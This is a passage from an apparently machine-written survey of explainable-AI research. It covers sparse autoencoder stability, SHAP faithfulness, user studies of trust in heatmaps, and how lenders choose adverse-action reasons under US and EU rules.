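Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. The percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues' matching rule was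 looser.

They argue that the unstable features matter little. Switching off unstable features harmed the reconstruction much less than switching off stable ones, even when they switched off four times as many to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. As a group, these features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, even though their individual directions changed. Similarly, two surveyors can describe every point in a field exactly without sharing a direction, if one measures distances north and east and the other measures distances north-east and south-east.

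This is a good reply to the claim that unstable features are just noise, but it is a weaker defence of the labels, because each label describes a single feature, not a region. An engineer who reads one of these labels would have read a different one with another seed. Older autoencoders, which use a softer penalty to keep the features sparse, had almost no unstable features (0.3% to 0.6%), but they reproduced 83% to 86% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from features that recur across runs, and these lost almost no accuracy. Developers can therefore avoid much of the instability if they have the computing power to train several autoencoders.

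### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the saliency-map randomisation test to autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and labelled the features. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. The scores fell to chance when they replaced every word with fresh noise, so the labels probably reflect patterns in the text that remain after it passes through a random network.

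Heap and colleagues did find differences between the features of trained and random models. Features from random models mostly responded to one particular word, while features from the later layers of trained models responded to wider groups of words. The average label score did not reflect this difference. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found a similar pattern with Pythia 1B. The trained model's autoencoders did much better on most tests that use known concepts, but only slightly better on label scores, and the random model's did better on one test. Stability across seeds separated trained from random models more clearly. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the stable features largely disappeared when GPT-2's weights were random, but many labels still scored well.

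Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They started its feature directions at random and then either froze them or let them move only a limited distance. In a third version, they froze the weights that decide when each feature is active. These are their headline results:

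| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Calling the directions "partly random" favours the critics, because the reconstruction figure comes from the version whose directions could move until their similarity to the starting point fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit still has a component of 0.6, perpendicular to the starting direction, that training can set freely (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When the directions were completely frozen, reconstruction fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training the directions therefore helps, although the label score is a poor measure of the improvement.

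Korznikov and colleagues also trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. They describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders. That seems right for the experiments on language models, but the artificial test results are harder to attribute to the evaluation methods, because the autoencoders themselves missed most of the features.

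### Do SHAP scores predict what a feature does?

Even a stable, well-labelled feature may have no influence on the output. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attributions can identify the features that influence it. They took an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 and trained two classifiers on its features, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of Gradient × Input to score each feature's contribution to the classifiers' outputs. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

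On the neural classifier, the three methods' rankings of 116 features correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. They predicted the interventions less well:

| Rank correlation with the effect of increasing a feature | Linear classifier | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, size of the effect | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, direction of the effect | −0.05 | −0.16 |

Only the correlations for size were statistically significant. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they have found the features that matter. This is also a problem for combining methods by vote.

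The poor result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the test reviews and in the background reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same collection, so the sign of that difference is mostly due to chance. If the weight is 2 and the averages are 0.29 and 0.30, the average SHAP value is −0.02, although increasing the feature always raises the classifier's score. The weights themselves don't have this problem, and they predicted the direction with a correlation of 0.41. SHAP values for single reviews also predicted direction better than the averages did, but the correlations were only 0.09 to 0.14 among active features.

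The scores and the interventions also involved different models, since SHAP explained the classifiers and the interventions changed GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose to intervene on GPT-2 because people want to know about the language model. The linear classifier's weights give exactly how its score responds to each feature, yet they predicted the direction of the effects in GPT-2 only moderately well. This suggests that the classifier and GPT-2 use the features somewhat differently, so explaining a classifier trained on a model's features may not explain the model.

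A further test used 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When the edit added a positive or negative clause, SHAP identified the features that had changed with an AUC of 0.79. When the edit deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, barely above chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. They tested only one model, one autoencoder and one task, but they sensibly take the result as a warning that other features may still carry a concept when switching off a single feature has no effect.

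## Do explanations help people trust and decide better?

Holmberg argued that ambiguous explanations can't justify people's trust or support their actions. Most of the tests described so far involve no users. Testing his claim requires experiments in which people work with explanations, and a definition of trust that distinguishes well-founded trust from unfounded trust.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

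*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust relative to a "contract", meaning a specific thing the model should do, such as classify correctly or treat people of different races equally. A person trusts the model with a contract if they believe the model can fulfill it and accept the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy if it can actually fulfill the contract. Reliance refers to how people act, regardless of what they believe. In an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a physician relies on a medical model by accepting its predictions.

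Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If a user trusts an accurate model because of its attractive interface, that trust is unwarranted, because it would remain if the model got worse. Researchers can test this by measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The more trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it is warranted. Other researchers call trust calibrated when it matches the model's real ability.

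A rise in trust or reliance is therefore not a success in itself. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. People accept 70% of both its right and its wrong answers without explanations, and 90% of both with explanations. Whenever they reject an answer, they give the opposite one.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
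|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| With explanations | 72 | 18 | 74 |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. With explanations, people accept 90% of its answers instead of 70%, and the increase is the same for right and wrong answers. They now make 74 correct decisions instead of 62, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accepting every answer would give them 80 correct decisions. If the model got only 40 answers right, the same rise in acceptance would reduce the correct decisions from 46 to 42. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can't distinguish greater acceptance from better judgment of the answers.

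### More trust in a less accurate network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three kinds of network. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, and the third had adversarial training plus a layer that smooths the network's internal signals. The students rated their agreement with "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.14 for those with the smoothing layer.

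The students gave the smoothed networks higher trust ratings, even though those networks were right about 80% of the time on the two datasets that supplied the pictures, compared with about 90% for the ordinary ones. The smoothed networks did deserve more trust to handle deliberately altered images, getting 54% to 67% of them right, against 5% to 10% for the ordinary networks. But the students rated maps, not accuracy figures, and their comments were mostly about how noisy or clear the maps looked. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, these ratings may not measure trust at all, because the students risked nothing if the network was wrong.

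### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured behaviour as well as opinions. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, mostly on bird species that few people know, and hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Three methods built into the network itself did little better, and participants still believed 54% to 63% of the wrong predictions.

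Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The experiment shows that the explanations gave participants little help in spotting errors, but it doesn't quite show confirmation bias, because there was no group without explanations and people who have to guess may tend to answer "right" anyway.

In a harder task, participants saw four candidate classes, each with its own map, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose correctly in 71.2% of cases when the network was right but in only 26.4% when it was wrong. When the network was wrong, they could still identify the class it had chosen 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore helped participants identify the network's choice but were almost no help in judging whether it was correct.

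Participants still valued explanations. For low-risk uses, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate, and for high-risk uses, 10.9 points. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to put fine-grained numbers on vague qualities and for hiding values that some of the networks use. These criticisms weaken the results for networks that compare an image with stored examples, but not those for Grad-CAM.

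In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and asked them to decide whether the label was right. Most participants also saw one kind of visual aid. One aid was Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the region of a given size that gives the label the highest score. As a control, one group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most conspicuous object without using the network being explained. Another group saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

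| Visual aid | Correct judgements, everyday objects | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Heatmaps appeared useless in this test, where two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the images to fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions, where most labels are right. For everyday objects, the estimates were 80.8% for an automatic rule based on confidence, 84.8% for people who saw the confidence, and up to 88.8% for people with heatmaps. For dogs, people with heatmaps scored below the automatic rule.

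The effect in the invented example may account for part of the difference, because participants with explanations tended to accept more labels, while those with the control heatmap tended to reject more. Nguyen and colleagues compare the tendency to accept with a text experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decision whether or not it was right. The control heatmap makes it harder to credit the gain to explanation, because it too brought people well above the automatic rule on everyday objects, although it contained no information about the network.

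### Predicting what the model will do

People who fail to catch a model's errors might still learn how it works. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people learn this, using 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and the model's outputs, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its outputs for seven new images. The new images had no heatmaps, so the earlier heatmaps could help only if participants had learned a rule from them.

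Each of the three tasks used a different model. The first distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third was a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the accuracy of participants' predictions in the last round.

| Heatmaps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
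|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

This is good evidence that people can learn something true about a model from heatmaps. The gain for huskies and wolves is large, and the unrelated heatmap rules out that participants just paid more attention when shown something colourful. Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion clearly helped with the huskies. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients clearly helped with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

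Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed on the fox task because they show which part of an image the model used but not what it detected there, as with the Komodo dragon's tail. Highlighted snow behind a husky makes the model's rule nearly obvious, but highlighted ears don't show how the model distinguishes two kinds of fox. They also found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. However, they compared only three tasks, which also differed in the network used and its error rate.

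### Do benchmark scores predict usefulness?

All three teams checked whether automatic scores identify the explanations that help people. Colin and colleagues found at most a weak relationship, possibly a negative one, between a method's deletion score and its usefulness to people. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Nguyen and colleagues compared three localisation scores, including the pointing game, with the accuracy of people's judgements and found correlations from −0.12 to 0.22. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between similar scores and participants' confidence in a prediction.

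The three teams' results show that a developer can't choose a method by its deletion or localisation score and assume that users will benefit. Faithfulness may still matter to users, since both scores are unreliable measures of it and none of the teams compared usefulness with results on a known-answer benchmark.

### Finding a shortcut nobody has mentioned

Developers often use explanations to find spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three such features: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the feature to an image of another class switched the output to the class paired with that feature more than 85% of the time, and as normal if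 this happened less than 10% of the time.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced the output, or only the model's predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features and gave the other no warning. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect the fault. With the warning, only TCAV helped, and only for features that people could see, so it did not help with the blur.

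Much of this follows from how the methods work. A saliency map can highlight a hospital tag only in an image that has one, so someone who inspects only ordinary images, without the tag, will never see it highlighted. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of ordinary images from faulty and normal networks and found them too similar to reveal the fault reliably. The maps could also give false alarms by highlighting a planted feature that the network did not use. Earlier work, including a 2020 study by Adebayo and others, had found that some attributions could expose spurious features, but in that work the researchers already knew which feature to look for.

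This is consistent with the success with huskies. The shortcut there was the background, so Colin and colleagues' participants could see it in every image they studied. They also saw many outputs in a row and had to work out a rule rather than judge the model overall.

### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence for heatmaps comes from experts doing tasks close to their normal work. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran two preregistered experiments. In one, workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from an AI model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

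Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy on normal cases and the accuracy on defective or diseased ones. The second row is 100% minus the reported share of wrong outputs that people overruled.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
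| Wrong AI outputs followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The heatmaps in the factory study did what a useful explanation should do. Workers who saw them followed the model more when it was right and less when it was wrong, and took no longer than workers without them, at about five seconds a picture. Nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the model's 95.6%. Workers who saw only the model's score would, on average, have done better by always following it.

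The radiologists also improved, but they followed more of the model's wrong outputs as well as more of its right ones, much as in the invented example. They still caught 90.4% of diseased X-rays, so the whole gain came from correctly clearing more normal X-rays, about 77% instead of 68%. That would spare some patients needless further tests, but it gives hospitals no reason to expect radiologists to catch more of the model's mistakes.

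### Something to check

The most plausible reason for the difference is that the workers could check what the heatmap highlighted against a picture of a faultless product. If the map highlighted one corner of a circuit board, they could compare that corner in both pictures and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion, which is the difficult part. Nguyen and colleagues' participants were worse off, since few of them knew what the highlighted part of a rare dog breed should look like.

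The comparison can't prove this, because the two experiments also differed in their participants, images and model accuracy. No group saw unrelated heatmaps, so it is unclear whether the workers learned anything about the model or simply looked in the right place, though the difference hardly matters for the factory.

Research on language models suggests the same. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely make people and AI perform better together because they don't help people verify the answer. Zhu and colleagues propose a way to measure whether explanations help with this. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without seeing the model's justification. The score is the reader's accuracy with the justification, averaged over the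 four groups. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if the model is nearly always right.

In a small test, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without the model's written justification and 80.9% with it, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. Three language models that had to judge without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% on the same problems when given the justification. Unlike the models, the students could already check the answers themselves. Written proofs and heatmaps are different kinds of explanation, but both seem to help when they supply a checkable step that the reader was missing.

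### Does trust adjust with experience?

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied calibration directly in a preregistered study of 418 people in Britain. Each participant rated 15 predictions by a model that detects skin cancer, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. The researchers varied the introduction, showing some participants that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the model's output. They also varied the set of 15 cases, so that the model performed better for some participants than for others.

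Average trust was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants who had seen the demonstration judged individual predictions differently from those who had seen no examples, but the two groups' answers to a general trust questionnaire did not differ reliably after the researchers controlled for prior attitudes.

Experience was unlikely to help, because participants did not learn the true diagnoses and so could not see when the model was wrong. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration of trust in individual predictions. Ventura and colleagues infer from this that people noticed how well the model was doing, but the set of cases could affect calibration even if nobody noticed, because the researchers measured calibration as the distance between trust and the model's performance. If everyone reported trust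 of 0.7, people who saw a model with 70% accuracy would be perfectly calibrated and people who saw one with 50% would be off by 0.2. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw trust ratings, which don't have this problem.

Every participant saw the saliency map, so the study can't show whether the map helped or harmed. But the results suggest that a map, two scores and a careful introduction are not enough to calibrate trust when people never find out who was right.

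### How rarely researchers ask

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned testing with people. They read those 253 and counted 128 that had run such a test, or 0.7% of the total.

The true share is probably a good deal higher. Suh and colleagues did not check the other 18,001 papers, and they searched for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" but not "user study". Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey put the share of papers with user studies at 11%, and an earlier survey that Suh and colleagues cite put it at one in five. Even these figures are low for a field that aims to make models understandable to people. The studies also vary in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and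 some asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable.

### How much of this is due to ambiguity?

The experiments test explanations as a whole, and an explanation can be unhelpful for reasons other than ambiguity. It may be unfaithful, users may ignore it, or it may not address what they want to know. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looking for faults in models relied much more on the predicted labels than on the heatmaps, so clearer heatmaps might not have helped them.

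None of these experiments isolated the effect of ambiguity, which would require varying the number of readings an explanation allows while keeping everything else the same. Colin and colleagues came closest with their three tasks, and their results fit Holmberg's view that heatmaps are too vague when the highlighted location alone doesn't reveal the reason. Xuan and colleagues' credit-card experiment varied the help people had in reading a SHAP chart. Better help reduced misreadings, but the experiment measured comprehension rather than trust or decisions.

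Two of the results suggest that ambiguity is neither sufficient nor necessary for an explanation to fail. The factory workers' heatmaps did not show what was wrong with a product or why the model thought so, but they still helped a great deal because the workers only needed to know where to look. Adebayo and colleagues told participants about possible spurious features, which should have removed much of the ambiguity in the SmoothGrad maps, but the maps still did not help participants reject the faulty model.

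## When can a decision rest on an explanation?

The heatmaps changed the factory workers' decisions, and the new decisions were more often right. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge explanations by results of this kind. They call interpretability research actionable if its insights guide actions towards a goal outside the research, such as better performance or safety. An action here is a decision that someone would not have made without the insight.

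Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" has almost none. Validation is the evidence that the action helps. The factory heatmaps do well on both, because the workers knew which part of the product to compare with a faultless one and an experiment showed that this helped.

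Validation matters more than it seems from the definition, because when a heatmap leads a radiologist to follow a wrong output, she has also made a decision she would not have made otherwise.

### What doctors and teachers would do

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with explanations. The doctors imagined an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined one that places students in computer science courses. Each participant thought aloud while looking at a mock screen. The researchers catalogued 60 actions: 13 within the AI system (such as requesting more information), 17 outside it (such as calling a pharmacist) and 30 in the user's mind (such as thinking of alternatives). They linked these actions to 12 kinds of information.

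Mental actions came up 2,190 times, actions within the system 200 times, and actions outside it 270 times. One doctor said that information about the model's variables would increase their trust in it, then added, "I know that's not an active verb." Mansi and colleagues count this as an action, but under Orgad and colleagues' definition it would count only if it led to a decision. The stricter definition is safer, since people can also come to trust a less accurate model more. The large total for mental actions also depends partly on the coding, which identified 2,660 actions in 737 quotations, an average of 3.6 each. Participants described what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

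The list of 12 kinds of information is more useful. Participants most often wanted cross-references to sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards. An attribution supplies at most one of the 12 kinds, the connection between the model's variables and its output. Another kind, alternative outcomes, requires running the model again with different inputs. Most of the rest are facts such as who built the system, what data they used and whom to contact about a mistake.

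### Repairing a model, judging an output, changing an outcome

An engineer debugging a model needs a lead she can test, so ambiguity does her little harm. The explanation can be complicated and implausible as long as it is faithful enough to lead her to the fault. Before she relies on a repair, Orgad and colleagues would want evidence that it changes the targeted behaviour, leaves other behaviour alone and works better than ordinary methods such as further training.

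A doctor deciding whether to accept or override a single model output needs evidence about whether that output is correct. A faithful explanation of the model isn't enough, because a model can base a wrong diagnosis on a relevant part of the lung. The explanation has to give the doctor something she can check independently in the time available. It also has to stay the same from one run to the next, or she can't act on it with confidence.

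A refused applicant needs to know what would have to change for the model to approve her. Research on algorithmic recourse, which studies how people can obtain a better outcome, uses "actionable" in this narrower sense. The change has to be possible for her and large enough to reverse the decision. It also has to still be enough when she reapplies, which the bank can't guarantee if it retrains the model before then. Exact attributions may not provide any of this, as the example of the applicant with two flaws showed.

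### The reasons a lender must give

Since 1976, amendments to the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act have required a lender that refuses credit to give its "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes in the law's history. Making lenders explain their decisions was meant to discourage discrimination, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they could improve their finances or correct errors.

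The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rules, gives its official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. Under this interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The CFPB does not require a fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", for example. A notice can therefore comply with the rules without telling the applicant which way a factor counted.

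Lenders do not have to use any particular method to choose the reasons. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, which compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, Nair and colleagues, proposed a procedure for more complex models, and the company later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues describe these steps:

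1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand. Several measures of credit history might form one factor.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model approves.
3. Express the model's predicted probability of default, p, as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), for both the applicant and the reference. Higher values are worse for the applicant.
4. Divide the difference among the factors with Shapley values.
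5. Give the factors with the largest contributions as the principal reasons.

### Compared with whom?

The example with late payments and open loans showed that the choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose now that each late payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds and each 10% of the credit limit in use adds 0.25. The applicant has two late payments and uses 70% of her limit.

| Reference profile | Contribution of late payments | Contribution of credit use |
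|---|---|---|
| Strong: no late payments, 10% in use | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Just approved: no late payments, 50% in use | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Just approved: two late payments, 10% in use | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average of the two just-approved profiles: one late payment, 30% in use | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Nair and colleagues' procedure allows several kinds of reference, including the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant. Their example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the boundary because the notice explains why the bank refused the application rather than approving it, and because one of the official methods uses applicants who only just passed. They also argue that an applicant learns more from the standard she missed than from a much stronger profile.

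That seems right, but it still leaves more than one possible reference. The two just-approved profiles in the table have the same score, but using them as references puts different factors first. The rules don't require a reference at the approval boundary either, since the other official method uses the average of all applicants. Averaging the just-approved applicants removes the choice between individual profiles. None of these references takes into account that the applicant can pay down a card but can't undo a late payment.

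### Which reasons come first?

Interactions between factors are a harder problem. In Shanklin and colleagues' earlier example, a short credit history and heavy credit use add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together. Shapley values assign 2 to each, so both rank below delinquency (3) and recent inquiries (2.5).

To show what this ranking assumes, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote it as a measure of faithfulness. For a notice N that names k of the m factors, the score is

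score(N) = correlation between [drop in log-odds when the factors in D take the reference's values] and [share of N's k reasons that are in D]

where D is a random group of factors, chosen with a probability proportional to

1 / [C(m, |D|) × |D| × (m − |D|)]

Here |D| is the number of factors in the group, and C(m, |D|) is the number of groups of that size. This score ranks notices of equal length exactly as the average Shapley value does. With four factors, 4/11 of the weight goes to changing one factor, 3/11 to changing two and 4/11 to changing three. So most of the weight goes to changing several factors at once, though an applicant may be able to change only one.

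We can calculate the score for three possible notices and compare it with what the applicant would gain from each:

| Reasons in the notice | Average Shapley value | Score | Drop from the more useful single repair | Drop from repairing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Credit use, delinquency | 2.5 | 0.60 | 4 | 7 |
| Credit history, credit use | 2 | 0.43 | 4 | 4 |

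The procedure chooses the notice in the first row. An applicant who can repair only one factor would gain more from either of the other notices, and one who repairs everything her notice lists would gain most from the second. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, the chosen notice would give her no reason to check it. Naming all four factors would solve this problem, but she still wouldn't know that repairing either her history or her credit use removes the whole joint penalty.

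Shanklin and colleagues leave the treatment of interactions open and don't conclude that the Shapley ranking is wrong. The Shapley ranking divides a joint effect between two factors, which avoids counting it in full for both. But this supports the ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the difference in scores, and the rules don't define the phrase that way. The educational purpose favours factors whose correction would help most. However, ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone credits neither factor when either is enough for a penalty.

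The official methods don't settle the question because they suit scorecards, which give each factor its own points. A model with interactions may have no separate score for credit use to compare with an average, so it is unclear what would count as "substantially similar" results. A bank could still help applicants by reporting which single changes, or pairs of changes, would have led to approval. The rules don't require this, but they do require accurate reasons and don't limit lenders to a bare list. Shanklin and colleagues' analysis is conceptual, so experiments are needed to show which kind of notice leads applicants to find errors or improve their finances.

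### The rules in 2026

The duty to give reasons still applies after several recent changes. In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance confirming that the duty applied fully to complex algorithms, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a further rule, published on April 22, 2026, which removed the "effects test". This test had allowed claims against lending policies with unequal effects on different groups, even without intent to discriminate. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Shanklin and colleagues note that it left the notices and the ban on intentional discrimination in place.

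*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the new rule on October 29. The lawsuit concerns discrimination protections more broadly, not the method of choosing reasons, so a ruling may not settle any of the questions about Shapley values.

Colorado is addressing errors more directly. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct inaccuracies. The applicant could then find the wrong figure for her credit use even if the notice left it out, although a list of data wouldn't explain the refusal.

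The European Union requires more explanation in some cases. Its data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile operator had refused a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that the court held she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Giving her the algorithm or a description of every computational step would not be enough. A list of factors can satisfy the American rules, but it would probably not be enough here either, since it doesn't show how the company used the data. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions involving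 high-risk systems.

### When the two sides have opposed interests

Several explanations of the same decision can be defensible, so even a bank that wants to help its applicants has to choose among them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, argues that explanations produced after the fact are unsuitable for legal transparency when the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. The bank may want a reason that is hard to contest, while the applicant wants one she can challenge. If there were a single correct explanation, an expert could compare the bank's version with it. Without one, the bank can choose the most convenient of the defensible explanations, and the applicant can't prove that it is wrong.

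The table of reference profiles shows how easy this could be. Suppose the bank's records of late payments are unreliable and it would rather applicants didn't check them. If it uses the just-approved profile with two late payments, the contribution of late payments is 0. This works for any factor, because a factor's Shapley value is always 0 when it is the same for the applicant and the reference. Every calculation would be correct, and the reference would be close to the approval boundary, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend.

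Bordt and colleagues show that banks could abuse explanations, but not how often they do. Whether a bank can do so also depends on who controls the choices behind an explanation. A regulator could require banks to fix the reference, the grouping of inputs, the treatment of interactions and the number of reasons before seeing any applications, and to use the same settings for everyone. A bank could then no longer choose a different explanation for each applicant.

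It could still choose settings that favour it on average, or design the model around them. The wrapper described earlier, which changed a text classifier's outputs only when words were missing, shows that developers can build a model to do well on a known test. Fixing the method also doesn't make it the right one, so applicants might all receive equally unhelpful reasons. An examiner with access to the model could do more by changing a disputed factor and checking whether the refusal stands. This would require agreement on which changes to test, but not on the best attribution method.

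### Models simple enough to read

Another answer is to avoid separate explanations altogether. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that researchers should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and concentrate on models that people can interpret directly, as Orgad and colleagues summarise her position. A scorecard is the clearest example for loans:

s(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₘ(xₘ)

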